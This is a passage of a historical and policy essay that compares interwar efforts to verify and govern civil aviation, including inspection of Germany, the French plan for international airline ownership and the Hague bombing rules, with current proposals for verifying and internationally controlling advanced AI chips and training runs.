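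The Air Commission's sub-committee on civil aviation had planned to discuss supervision after drafting its rules, but had not reached it by the summer of 1932. That October, de Madariaga proposed that a new committee take over. His agenda covered regulation, publicity and the international regime, and allowed for "further measures" if necessary, but did not list supervision separately. The Air Commission held its last meeting five months later, with no agreed system of inspection.

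### Inspectors in German factories

The Allies had already tried much more intrusive inspection in Germany. Besides the commission that dealt with aircraft, they sent military inspectors to check whether factories were making weapons. This involved about 7,000 factories, according to the appendix by Vaynman and Volpe.

The inspectors often could not tell machines for making weapons from general-purpose ones, and Rheinmetall produced artillery under cover of developing railway equipment. Destroying every suspicious machine would have been safer, but the Allies also wanted reparations, and Germany argued that it needed its factories to pay them. The Allies left much of the machinery in place and relied on repeated surprise visits to check that nobody had gone back to making weapons.

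Inspectors who arrive unannounced can see what a machine is making that day, but neither the visit nor the machine's design shows what the owner will make after they leave the country. These inspections were also possible only because Germany had lost the war. It had to let foreign officers walk through its chemical works and engineering firms, whatever they might learn there. France and Britain would never have let German officers do the same in their factories, so a treaty among equals could not simply adopt the method.

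### Lipetsk and the flying schools

Unlike factories, pilots can go abroad to train. The German army ran a secret flying school in Lipetsk, south of Moscow. It removed the students from its official lists, and they travelled as civilians under false names. When one died in a crash, the army shipped the body home in a crate labelled as machine parts. By 1933 roughly 120 fighter pilots and 100 observers had trained there. The Soviet Union had not signed the Treaty of Versailles, so Allied inspectors had no right to inspect the school.

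Much of the basic training took place openly in Germany. The army sent future officers to the German Commercial Pilots' School, which also trained airline pilots, to learn to take off, navigate and land in bad weather. An Allied inspector could have attended these lessons without seeing anything illegal, because military and airline pilots start by learning the same skills. The army taught the skills that had no civilian purpose, such as air combat, at Lipetsk, so the training that inspectors could have recognised as military happened out of their sight.

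The wider secret leaked anyway when the *Manchester Guardian* reported on 3 December 1926 that Junkers had built a military aircraft factory in Russia and that Soviet ships had carried munitions to Germany. But on 12 December the Allies still agreed to withdraw their military inspectors from Germany by the end of January. On 16 December Philipp Scheidemann, a former head of the German government, attacked the army's dealings with Moscow in parliament, and the government fell the next day.

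In 1929 the Berlin weekly *Die Weltbühne* described secret military aviation work and hinted that some of the aircraft were in Russia. A German court later sentenced the editor, Carl von Ossietzky, and the writer, Walter Kreiser, to 18 months in prison for betraying military secrets, which more or less confirmed that the article was accurate. The draft convention would have let the Permanent Disarmament Commission call such people as witnesses, but it offered them no protection from their own governments.

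Foreign governments had evidence that Germany was breaking the treaty, though they lacked details such as how many pilots had trained at Lipetsk. In 1922, when they were still willing to use force, the Allies confiscated some of Germany's illegal aircraft. But after 1926 Britain and France were trying to improve relations with Germany, and enforcing the treaty might have meant occupying German territory again. When Germany openly announced its air force in March 1935, the League's Council condemned its rearmament, but Germany continued to rearm. Better inspection would have added little by then, because the main obstacle was that governments were unwilling to act.

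### Registering and locating AI chips

Existing laws rely on developers' own figures for training compute, but an AI treaty between rivals could not. Most proposals for checking compliance start with the chips, because only a few plants can make the most advanced ones.

In a chip register, each manufacturer would record every advanced chip it made, and each owner would report where the chip was. Inspectors would then ask to see a random sample. Suppose a country has secretly moved 1 per cent of its registered chips. If the inspectors choose 300 chips, the chance that at least one is missing is:

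1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95 per cent

The sample can stay at about 300 even if the country has millions of chips, since the chance of detecting missing chips depends on the share that is missing. To stop owners from swapping labels, manufacturers could build a secret digital key into each chip. The chip would use its key to answer a challenge that no other chip could answer correctly.

A register of chips reveals how much computing each company has, which its competitors would like to know, and where it is, which an enemy's air force would like to know. Governments have not set up an international register, and one that began now would miss many chips already in use. If SemiAnalysis is right, around a million chips may have been smuggled into China, and their owners would be unlikely to register them. China would also have to register the chips its own companies make, which American export officials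 cannot count.

Location checks could show that a chip had not moved without sending anyone to see it. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if a reply reaches a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most about 1,000 kilometres away:

200,000 km per second × 0.01 seconds ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

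The chip cannot be in Shanghai, because Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore. An owner can delay a reply to make a chip seem further away, but cannot make the signal travel faster. The check reveals very little else. Its main weakness is that someone who extracted the secret key could answer from a different machine.

This method is close to practical use. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built optional location software, available first for its newest chips. Smugglers would not install it, so the software would help enforce a treaty only if chips could not work without it. It also would not catch a Chinese company that lawfully rented a chip in Singapore, because the chip would be where its owner said it was.

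### Satellites and electricity

Governments can watch data centres without anyone's permission. Large ones need substations, cooling equipment and many months of construction, all of which satellites can photograph. Epoch AI already uses such photographs, along with building permits, to estimate the power of the largest sites. The method works for very large sites and reveals few secrets, since the buildings are in plain view. In the 1920s governments checked the naval treaties in much the same way, through intelligence reports on shipyards.

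Smaller sites are the problem. The table shows how long different numbers of H100s would take to finish a training run, assuming each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling.

| Chips | Power (megawatts) | Days for 10^25 operations | Days for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 289 | 2,894 |
| 10,000 | 15 | 29 | 289 |
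| 100,000 | 150 | 3 | 29 |

A site with 1,000 chips uses about as much electricity as 1,200 American homes, and a government could hide it in a factory or on a military base. Such a site would reach the European threshold of 10^25 operations in less than ten months. A 10,000-chip site would be harder to hide, but its 15 megawatts would not be unusual for heavy industry. Newer chips do more work for each unit of electricity, so the same training run will fit in smaller buildings every year. Satellites could therefore support a treaty that limited only the very largest training runs, but not one with a limit near the European threshold.

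They also don't show what a visible data centre is doing. Electricity meters can help a little. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls together. But these swings can disturb the local grid, so operators have good reasons to smooth them out, and an inspector can then learn much less from the meters.

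### Telling training from inference

A treaty might let a country run its existing models freely but limit the training of new ones. Inspectors would then need to tell the two apart, and the traffic between chips is the best clue. When groups of chips train a model with 400 billion parameters, the groups have to share a correction for every parameter at each step, which is about 800 gigabytes at two bytes per correction. By comparison, a 500-token answer from the same model is about two kilobytes of text.

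Inspectors could therefore divide a data centre into small groups of chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. Customers would still get their answers, but a large training run would be very slow. A device on each cable could check the amount of traffic without reading its contents, so the operator would reveal little.

Two developments have made this less reliable. In reinforcement learning, chips spend much of their time generating attempts at problems, which looks like inference, and only occasionally need an updated copy of the model. Researchers have also learned to train with less communication between chips. In 2023, a team at Google DeepMind trained language models on separate groups of chips that communicated 500 times less than usual, with similar results. The models were small, and the method may be less efficient at the largest scale. But a limit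 on communication speed that would have stopped training in 2022 might now only slow it down.

### Checking the record of a training run

Inspectors could also ask a developer to keep a record of each training run. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* describes a version of this idea. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model and gives the inspectors a fingerprint of it. This is a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered the copy, but it does not reveal the model. Later the inspectors pick some stretches of the run, repeat the calculations from one saved copy to the next, and compare the results.

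Suppose the record covers 10,000 stretches and the inspectors repeat 100 of them, which takes 1 per cent of the computing used in the original run. If the developer has falsified 5 per cent of the stretches, the inspectors have a 99.4 per cent chance of finding at least one. If it has falsified only 10 stretches, the chance is about 10 per cent. Ten stretches might be enough to hide training on a small set of forbidden material, such as data on pathogens.

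Repeating the calculations is hard because chips round off numbers, so adding them in a different order gives slightly different answers. Inspectors have to allow for these differences without letting a developer use them to hide cheating. They also need the training data and the saved copies of the model, which are the developer's most valuable secrets.

A record covers only the run it describes, so a developer could hand over perfect records of one model while training another on undeclared chips. To rule this out, the inspectors would have to account for the working time of every large group of chips, and for that they would again need the register.

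### Inspectors in the data centre

On-site inspectors could count chips, trace cables and install monitoring devices. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares precedents from other treaties for their lessons on AI. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit civilian nuclear plants. Under the START treaty of the 1990s, American and Russian inspectors permanently monitored some of each other's missile sites and could check any vehicle or container large enough to hold a banned item. For AI chips, that rule would extend to suitcases, whereas an intercontinental missile needs a very large container.

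Inspecting a data centre could also expose more than inspecting a missile factory, because many customers share it. The same hall may process hospital records, a bank's payments and work for an intelligence service. Even a floor plan could help a saboteur. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a proposed system for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because of concerns about proprietary information. Companies that have spent billions of dollars on a model would probably object at least as strongly.

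Inspectors can miss things even where they have access. According to Wasil and colleagues, an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and defectors revealed the Soviet biological weapons programme. Some AI proposals therefore give people a formal role in verification. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification. One is security features built into chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programmes.

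Several layers are needed because each is imperfect. If each layer had an even chance of missing a violation, and the layers failed independently, all six would miss it only about 1.6 per cent of the time. But they might not fail independently. A government that can order engineers to tamper with monitoring devices can probably also frighten staff into silence, as the treatment of Ossietzky was meant to do. Baker and his co-authors thought the six layers could eventually work, but warned that engineers had yet to build or thoroughly test many of the technologies.

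### Proving compliance without showing the model

Cryptography might let inspectors verify limits on AI without learning the secrets that an inspection would otherwise expose. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could, in principle, prove that it trained a model with fewer than 10^25 operations, or that a model passed an agreed test, while keeping the parameters secret.

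The difficulty is that proving a calculation takes far more work than doing it. In 2024 a system called zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had done one round of calculation correctly, which normally takes a fraction of a second. Proving training is harder. Another system that year, Kaizen, needed about 15 minutes for each training step of an image model with just 10 million parameters. A run on 15 trillion tokens, with 16 million tokens in each step, has about 940,000 steps. At 15 minutes a step, the proofs would take almost 27 years, even for a model that small. Newer systems are faster and many machines can share the work, but for a model 40,000 times larger, proving the training would still take enormously longer than doing it.

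A cheaper method is to trust the hardware. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area that even their owner cannot read, and then sign a statement of what they ran. Nvidia has offered this feature since the H100. It slows the work only slightly, so developers could use it on real models. But in October 2025 researchers published an attack called TEE.fail. They extracted the secret signing keys from Intel and AMD processors using equipment that cost less than $1,000, and showed that an attacker could use those keys to fake statements about work on Nvidia's chips. The attack requires physical access to the machine. That requirement protects an ordinary cloud customer fairly well, but under a treaty the party suspected of cheating would have that access because it owns the building.

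A third possibility is a small data centre that both sides have inspected and neither controls. The developer would send in encrypted copies of its model and records, the machines would repeat part of the work, and only a pass or a fail would come out. This avoids the extra computation that zero-knowledge proofs require, and both sides could guard the building. They would still have to make sure the result revealed no secrets, and agree on where the chips came from.

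That last question may be the hardest to settle. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, point out that an agreement's political prospects can depend on whether its parties can check on one another, and any check that runs on a chip depends on the company that made it. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained hidden ways to track them or shut them down, which Nvidia denied. American lawmakers had been calling for location tracking on exported chips, which would reassure Washington but made Beijing suspicious.

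## Placing civil aviation, or advanced AI, under international ownership

Inspectors can report what a government does with its aircraft or chips, but the government still has them. At Geneva, France went further and proposed that if nobody could reliably tell a large airliner from a bomber, no nation should own large airliners, and an international body should run them instead. Some writers now propose similar arrangements for the largest AI data centres and the most capable models. Under all these plans, the machines would still be on some country's territory, where its government could seize them.

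### The French memorandum of April 1932

The French delegation presented its plan on 14 April 1932 as a basis for discussion in the Air Commission. According to the League of Nations text, bodies called International Air Transport Unions would own every transport aeroplane above a certain empty weight. Governments would forbid anyone else in their territory to own or fly one.

The French left the weight threshold for aeroplanes as "x" tons, with separate unknowns for seaplanes and airships, and admitted in a footnote that governments might have to limit engine power as well. International ownership therefore still required a dividing line. The de Havilland Dragon, a small British airliner that first flew in November 1932, weighed little more than a tonne empty, less than even the strictest limit delegates had suggested for bombers. De Havilland sold Iraq an armed version that could carry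 sixteen 20-pound bombs.

The French wanted all of Europe in one aviation union and accepted that other parts of the world might form their own. Every member state would have a seat in its union's assembly, which would decide which air routes to open, change or close. A council would prepare these decisions and award the routes to international operating companies, and a managing committee would supervise the companies. The French left the voting rules for later.

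The operating companies would take their directors and pilots from the member states in fair proportion, though the French did not ask for every crew to be mixed. Mechanics and other ground staff could all come from the country where they worked. The states would still own the airfields.

Each union would also choose the types of aircraft it bought and divide the orders among its members according to their industrial capacity. Letting the union choose the aircraft would have closed a gap in the draft convention of 1930, in which governments only promised not to prescribe military features for airliners. A government would have found it hard to add a bomb bay to a design that an international council had specified. But national factories would still have built the aircraft, and their engineers would have known how to alter them for military use.

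The League would supervise the unions and have a permanent right to requisition their aircraft. Member states would promise never to requisition or capture the aircraft, and to help the League if it requisitioned them.

### The economic case

The French also expected the unions to save money. European governments subsidised competing airlines, and a single organisation could end the duplication. Suppose two national airlines each fly a ten-seat aircraft between the same two capitals every day, carrying four passengers. One aircraft could carry all eight for about half the cost.

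The League's Air Transport Co-operation Committee, made up largely of aviation officials, had begun to study such questions two years earlier. The League of Nations' *Minutes of the First Session* (1930) record a complaint from Emile de Veer, head of the Dutch air service, about a new article in the main treaty on air navigation. The article let a government admit one foreign airline and refuse another. De Veer feared that governments would also insist that their own airlines fly the part of a route that crossed their territory, which would harm long international routes.

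But the committee was looking for ways separate airlines could cooperate, and it did not address the specifically military problem. De Veer's complaint also suggested a simpler remedy than common ownership, which was to let every airline cross every frontier.

The committee had little evidence to offer when the Disarmament Conference needed advice in May 1932. Henri Bouché, a French aviation editor who was studying the question for the committee, describes the episode in *Economics of Air Transport in Europe* (1935). A sub-committee had two days to give its opinion on a main European air network, without a preliminary report. Only four of its members had said how they thought the network should operate.

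Bouché then sent out questionnaires. The airlines' association, IATA, replied that it could not describe the agreements between its members. It may have been reluctant to, or it may not have had the records. Governments answered, but some left out figures that they or their airlines considered confidential. Bouché finished a provisional version in December 1933, nine months after the Air Commission had last met, so the delegates had to take the promised savings largely on trust.

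### An international air force

Many people who wanted international airlines also wanted an international air force, which could act against a country that turned airliners into bombers. Holman found support for such a force in every major British party. Labour promised both the airlines and the air force in its 1935 manifesto, and Winston Churchill became president of the British section of the New Commonwealth, a society that campaigned for an international police force.

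In 1934 Philip Noel Baker, a disarmament campaigner and former professor of international relations, published perhaps the most influential plan. The League would own about 1,000 aircraft, costing no more than £20 million a year, a fifth of what Europe was spending on national air forces. The chief of staff would come from a small country such as Sweden or the Netherlands. The bases would also be in small countries, because a powerful government might seize aircraft stationed on its soil and use them against a weaker neighbour.

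Noel Baker wanted the force to have only fighters. He doubted that fighters could stop modern bombers, but he assumed governments would already have disbanded their air forces, leaving only converted airliners to shoot down. In peacetime, detachments at airfields across Europe would watch for conversions. If a country attacked anyway, the force would destroy the airfields that country was using. As a last resort, the League would send other countries' airliners to bomb the aggressor's cities.

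That last resort depended on the conversion that the plan was supposed to prevent. The French plan had a similar weakness. The League could have used requisitioned airliners to carry troops, but to get bombers it would have needed airliners that were easy to convert, and those were also the ones most worth seizing.

In 1935 the journalist Jonathan Griffin published a scheme for a single company, World Airways, that would own the world's aircraft and airfields. No country could supply more than 10 per cent of the staff. The public would buy shares at post offices, and the company could not insure its property against war, so ordinary investors everywhere would lose money in a war. In a crisis the company could withdraw its aircraft from the countries involved. Two-thirds of the governments, not counting any at war, could order it to act against an aggressor.

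The historian Waqar Zaidi explains the thinking behind these plans in *Controlling Scientific War* (2021), a chapter of his book on what he calls technological internationalism. Campaigners such as Noel Baker came to see weapons as products of modern science, and disarmament as work for experts backed by a powerful international organisation. Aircraft seemed to police large parts of the British Empire cheaply and effectively, so campaigners believed aircraft could enforce international law too. On the Cambridge Blog, Zaidi describes people who hoped to secure peace by controlling and using the same technologies that threatened it.

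Critics attacked this reasoning. The pacifist Helena Swanwick thought that a country expecting the League to rule against it might strike first. J.M. Spaight, a lawyer at the Air Ministry, argued that the League would have to become a superstate before it could command an air force, and that no nation would let it decide on war and peace. According to *Organised Militarism in Interwar Britain*, a study of two British pressure groups, Zaidi considers the campaigners' faith in bombing closer to militarism than to pacifism.

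### Objections at Geneva and in London

In February 1933 Britain asked the General Commission to consider abolishing military aviation and controlling civil aviation. The Taranaki Daily News reported the debate in *Regulation of Aviation* (1933). Anthony Eden warned of "stark tragedy" if governments left aviation unregulated. Hugh Gibson, the American delegate, replied that the proposed control was neither feasible nor desirable in his country because of its peculiar geographical position. The commission appointed 18 members to draw up a list of questions.

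Gibson's objection made sense from an American point of view. No airliner of 1933 could have carried a useful load of bombs across the Atlantic and returned, and American airlines flew mostly within their own country. The airlines would have given up their aircraft to solve a European problem. But a scheme without the United States would have left out the makers of the Boeing 247, a fast all-metal airliner that first flew that month. A country that quarrelled with its union could have tried to buy airliners from the United States.

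The French plan was difficult for Britain because of its empire. Under the plan, a union could open a route between a country and its colonies at the government's request and award it to an international company, with the government paying any loss. Foreigners might therefore help to run Britain's air route to India. According to Holman, the Conservative MP Harold Balfour said that Britain could not "surrender our own right to develop on our own lines".

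Balfour belonged to the Air League, which lobbied for British air power. On 8 November 1932, two days before Baldwin's speech, the Air League and two other aviation bodies issued a memorandum to newspapers and every MP, claiming that abolishing military aircraft and internationalising civil ones would endanger Britain and make its imperial duties impossible. The Air Ministry also used imperial policing as its main argument against giving up bombing. The RAF's work in the empire convinced the Air League that Britain must keep its own aircraft, although the same work had encouraged Noel Baker's side to think that aircraft could police the world.

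Noel Baker later called the campaign by "air interests" a principal factor in the defeat of air disarmament. He was not a neutral witness, and *Organised Militarism in Interwar Britain* considers the Air League's influence difficult to measure. The Air League hesitated for more than a year before taking a position on the conference, and its later arguments were inconsistent. It described the bombing of frontier areas by national air forces as "humane and effective", but called bombing a hated means of warfare when the League of Nations might do it.

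Germany had reason to be suspicious too. Under the French plan, it would have handed its large airliners to a union in which France and its allies had votes, while France kept its own military aircraft. The value of the aircraft a state contributed could have counted toward its entrance fee, but this would not have made up for the difference in military strength. Germans who had seen the Nine Rules as an attempt to stifle their airlines were unlikely to welcome another French scheme for controlling them.

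By 1937 it was clear that neither Germany nor Italy would join an international air force. L.E.O. Charlton, a retired air commodore who supported the idea, then calculated that the force would have to be a third larger than the biggest national one. That meant about 3,000 aircraft, three times as many as Noel Baker had wanted.

### What seizure would have changed

Under the French plan, a government that wanted bombers would first have had to take the aircraft from an international company. This would not have been difficult, because the aircraft would have stood on state airfields, maintained by local mechanics and guarded by local police. If the company had 400 large aircraft in Europe and kept a quarter of them in one central country each night, that country could have seized 100 in a night. The company could have reduced this risk by ending more flights in small countries, but it would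 have needed most of its aircraft where passengers would board the next morning.

Foreign pilots could have refused to fly the aircraft, but a country with reserve officers and flying schools would have had other pilots, and Germany had many such pilots.

The main gain would have been an earlier warning. A national airline could fit bomb racks quietly in its own workshops, whereas an international company would notice within a day that 100 of its aircraft had not taken off. Suppose foreign governments needed 14 days to detect the conversion of a national airline but only one day to detect a seizure:

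| Response | Days needed after a hidden conversion begins | Days needed after a seizure |
|---|---|---|
| League Council, at its pace of 1925 | 21 | 8 |
| Britain mobilises one division | 35 | 22 |

If the conversion took 30 days, both responses would have come in time after a seizure, but only the League's would have come in time after a hidden conversion. If it took seven days, both responses would still have come too late. A government could also have made racks and bombs in advance, since the union would not have owned them, and then seized the aircraft at the last moment. Internationalisation would therefore have given other countries little time to stop an attack unless it was badly prepared.

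Seizure would also have been harder to excuse, because a government could not have described the theft of 100 aircraft as normal business. Other governments would still have had to be willing to act, and the League had been slow to condemn even Japan's open attack on Manchuria.

Noel Baker's fighters would have made the response much faster, because they could have attacked the airfields within hours. The French memorandum offered only a promise not to seize aircraft and whatever help other states gave the League. A union without an air force would have had to rely on the same governments whose slowness made people fear the bomber.

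### The atomic authority of 1946

American officials revived the idea of international ownership after the Second World War, this time for nuclear energy. AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* reprints an account of their plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. A United Nations agency, the Atomic Development Authority, would have owned and operated all mines, refineries and plants that produced material for nuclear reactions. It would also have licensed and inspected national power stations and supplied their fuel.

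The plan dealt with seizure more carefully than the French had. The authority would have spread its plants among countries, so that if one government seized the plants on its territory, others would still have had plants on theirs. The seizure would also have been an unmistakable warning, as a seizure of airliners would have been. The Soviet Union rejected the version the United States presented later that year.

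One study excerpted by AI Safety Fundamentals concludes that radical schemes like this can win wide support, even from sceptics, but that the support may not last. It also notes that in the 1940s states controlled nuclear technology and its economic value was uncertain, whereas private companies develop most AI and businesses everywhere already use it. An authority that tried to own all large stocks of AI chips would have to take over a working industry.

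### Licensing training runs while owners keep their chips

One recent proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), avoids that step. It is a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at all mental work.

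Companies would still own their chips, but each country would have 120 days to ensure that every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (which together cost about $500,000) was at a site it had declared to a joint technical body. Large data centres could stay where they were. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

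The United States and China would govern the agreement at first, each with a veto. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Each run between 10^22 and 10^24 would in effect need a licence, because American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve it in writing. The agreement would also restrict research on better training methods, because otherwise developers could build ever more capable models below the limit.

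A government that decided to break the agreement would already have the chips on its territory. If it expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, it could pass the limit in:

10^24 ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 25,000 seconds, or about seven hours

Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors be able to reach any site within 12 hours of landing at an international airport, so a new team might arrive too late to prevent the violation. But Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit below the level they consider dangerous. A run of 10^26 operations would take the same site 29 days, which leaves other governments some time to act.

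Those governments could start with diplomacy and sanctions and, if these failed, disable the data centre. Scher and his co-authors want chips concentrated in known places partly for this reason, and hope that the prospect would deter a government from trying. They accept that destroying the chips and the factories that make them would be safer, since a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They would keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI, much as the French wanted airliners to keep flying.

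The agreement would do less to prevent attacks that use existing models. It allows monitored data centres to run these models, so a government could use one of the models to search for flaws in another country's software without coming near the training limits.

### A jointly owned AI project

Other proposals would give several governments a share in building advanced AI. The philosopher William MacAskill outlines one in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. He calls the note a work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

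The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would pay companies to develop AGI for a joint project, which would own the resulting models. Nobody in a member country could train a model using more than 10^27 operations without the project's approval. Non-member countries that accepted this limit would receive a share of the profits and access to some models, while those that did not would lose all trade related to AI.

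Under MacAskill's proposal, China could buy shares but would not be a founder, because he assumes the United States would refuse to accept it as one. This would put China in a position somewhat like Germany's in 1932, with a strong industry and a minority vote in a body its rivals had designed. Scher and his colleagues give China the same veto as the United States, which makes their agreement easier for Beijing to accept and probably harder for Washington.

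The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to settle ordinary questions alone, and the other founders would share 15 per cent. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. Together, the founders would have 67 per cent of the votes, just enough to meet the voting threshold without anyone else's votes.

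The second condition matters because companies could buy shares but not vote. If companies bought the entire 23 per cent on sale to outsiders, and only the remaining shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, enough to reach two-thirds by itself. MacAskill includes the founders' consent in his summary but leaves it out of the draft treaty at the end.

### The Intelsat model

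MacAskill took the voting system from Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. He and Rose Hadshar describe its history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries set up Intelsat in 1964. The United States started with 60.1 per cent of the votes, but important decisions needed another 12.5 per cent, so it had to win over some of its allies. The network reached every continent by 1969.

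The arrangement became more equal over time. America had accepted that the members would renegotiate the terms, and in 1973 new agreements capped its share at 40 per cent. Intelsat became a private company in 2001, after cables and regional satellites had taken much of its business.

Intelsat shows that a leading power will sometimes share a valuable technology that it could have developed alone. The United States wanted a success in the space race and influence in developing countries, and imposing a network on other countries would have served both aims badly. However, armed forces built their own satellite systems, so no country had to give up a military capability to join.

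Seizure was also much less of a problem for Intelsat. Its satellites were in orbit and members owned only the ground stations, so a government that took over a station would have gained an antenna but not the satellites. In 2025 MacAskill and Hadshar left open how an AI project could hold a member to its promises once that member had gained a decisive advantage.

### Seizing a data centre

In his 2026 plan, MacAskill tries to answer that question with technical safeguards, mainly against the United States. The table compares his plan with the earlier ones.

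| Plan | Owner | Where the machines stand | Protection against seizure |
|---|---|---|---|
| French memorandum, 1932 | International unions | State airfields | The states' promise, and League action |
| World Airways, 1935 | One international company | The company's own airfields | Withdrawal of aircraft in a crisis |
| Acheson-Lilienthal, 1946 | A United Nations authority | Plants spread among countries | Other countries have plants too |
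| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Present owners | Declared sites in each country | Monitoring, sanctions, and disabling the site |
| Forethought, 2026 | A joint project | Half in the United States, half in other founding countries | Kill switches and divided encryption keys |

Leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. A working switch would cut response time from weeks to seconds, whereas nobody in Geneva could have remotely disabled an airliner in Berlin. But if any leader could use the switch alone, every member would depend on the judgement of the other eight leaders. If the leaders had to vote first, a government could use the chips until they reached a decision.

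The host country could also try to disconnect the switch. Engineers could prevent this by designing chips that stop unless they regularly receive a new signed permission. Before stopping, 100,000 seized H100s could still perform about 2.4 × 10^25 operations if each permission lasted a week, or about 3.5 × 10^24 if it lasted a day. The design would fail if the host's engineers, with physical access to the chips and unlimited time, could forge a permission. The TEE.fail attack on signing keys suggests that they might be able to.

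The project would also encrypt its models and divide them among the founders, so that opening one would require two-thirds of the founders to agree. This would protect a stored model fairly well. But the chips running a model have to be able to read it, so a government that seized a working data centre might be able to copy the model.

It is unclear why the United States would accept these restrictions. Forethought suggests that allies could offer money, researchers and a secure supply of chips, or threaten to withhold chipmaking machines. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced of these machines, so the allies have more bargaining power than they had over satellites. But MacAskill admits that many of the threats look unlikely today and would become plausible only if governments believed AGI was close.

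Noel Baker wanted the League's aircraft kept in small countries, where no powerful government could seize them. MacAskill would put half of the project's computing in the United States, partly because electricity is cheaper there but mainly to persuade the country to join. The US government, which would have the most to gain from taking over the project, would therefore have half of the project's computers on its own territory.

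## Banning a use instead of a machine

Governments can also leave a technology with its owners and forbid a particular act, such as bombing a city. Nobody then has to decide whether an airliner is a bomber, and airlines can buy whatever aircraft suit their passengers. But every country keeps what it needs to break the rule. The success of such a ban therefore depends on who can detect a breach, who can punish it, and how quickly the forbidden act could begin.

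### The Hague draft rules of 1923

The Washington Conference had left the rules on using aircraft for later. A commission of jurists from Britain, France, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States began writing them at The Hague in December 1922 and finished in February 1923. The commission's *Rules concerning the Control of Wireless Telegraphy in Time of War* (1923) covers air warfare in its second part.

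Article 22 banned bombing meant to terrorise civilians, injure non-combatants or damage private property of no military character. Article 24 allowed aircraft to bomb only military objectives, meaning targets whose destruction would give an obvious military advantage. The article listed troops, military works and depots, important and well-known arms factories, and transport lines used for military purposes.

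The limits on bombing depended on where the target was. Crews were not allowed to bomb towns far from the fighting on land, and they had to spare even an arms factory there if they could not hit it without bombing civilians indiscriminately. They could bomb a town close to the fighting if it was reasonable to presume that the troops there were important enough to justify the danger to civilians. In both cases, the attacker judged whether the conditions were met. Since crews needed a whole salvo to hit anything small, an honest commander would have had to spare most factories in built-up areas.

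Article 9 of the draft allowed a country at war to convert a civil aircraft, such as an airliner, into a military one as long as it did so on its own territory. The aircraft then had to carry a military mark and fly with a military commander and crew. The jurists considered a converted airliner as lawful as any other bomber if it attacked a lawful target.

A state whose forces broke Article 24 had to pay compensation, but the jurists created no court to decide when it owed any. They took more care over historic monuments, around which a country could declare a protected zone of up to 500 metres. Three neutral representatives would check that the country was not using the zone for military purposes.

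The Hague draft never came into force. In April 1930 Frederick Montague, a junior air minister, told the Commons that Britain had taken no steps to ratify the rules because the powers had not all agreed to them (Hansard 1930). The draft did influence legal thinking. Alexander (2007) argues that lawyers before the First World War saw non-combatants as citizens who shared their state's fate and deserved only minimal protection, and that the draft replaced the older categories with a distinction between military and civilian. Royse was more sceptical in *Aerial Bombardment*, and thought civilians had owed their safety mainly to the mechanical limits of weapons. If he was right, bombers had removed civilians' main protection, and the legal rules were a weaker substitute.

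### The resolution of 23 July 1932

The Disarmament Conference returned to the idea at the end of its first summer and adopted a resolution by 41 votes to 2, with Germany and the Soviet Union against. The resolution's air clauses appear in Hansard (1934). Under the first rule, which was unconditional, air attack on the civilian population "shall be absolutely prohibited". Under the second, governments would abolish all bombing among themselves, but only after agreeing on measures to make the ban effective. They would have to limit the number and characteristics of military aircraft, regulate civil aircraft, and put civil aircraft that exceeded the limits under an international regime.

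The second rule was meant to avoid the problem of defining a bomber by banning an act instead. But delegates would not trust the ban until someone had defined a bomber, so the rule still depended on the questions that the Air Commission had just failed to settle.

Salvador de Madariaga, the Spanish delegate, had to report on what to do next. In October he wrote that the first rule would be easy to draft because governments had already accepted it in July. But he thought it would remain "purely theoretical" unless governments also confined bombing to military objectives or gave it up altogether. He wanted them to settle the complete ban first, since that would give the protection of civilians practical meaning.

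If air forces may bomb railways, a government whose aircraft have destroyed a street of houses can claim that they were aiming at the station, and outsiders cannot tell from the deaths what the crew intended. The complete ban was much easier to police than the partial one because a single bomb would prove a breach, but it also required governments to give up a weapon that their air forces valued.

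No agreement followed. In June 1934 the General Commission told its Air Committee, chaired by de Madariaga, to resume work on the same list of questions.

### Bombing for "police purposes"

Britain wanted an exception to any ban on bombing. Its proposals of July 1932, recorded in Hansard, called for a complete ban "save within the limits to be laid down" by a convention. MacDonald's draft of March 1933 specifically allowed bombing for police purposes in outlying regions. The RAF used such bombing against rebellious tribes in places like the North-West Frontier of India.

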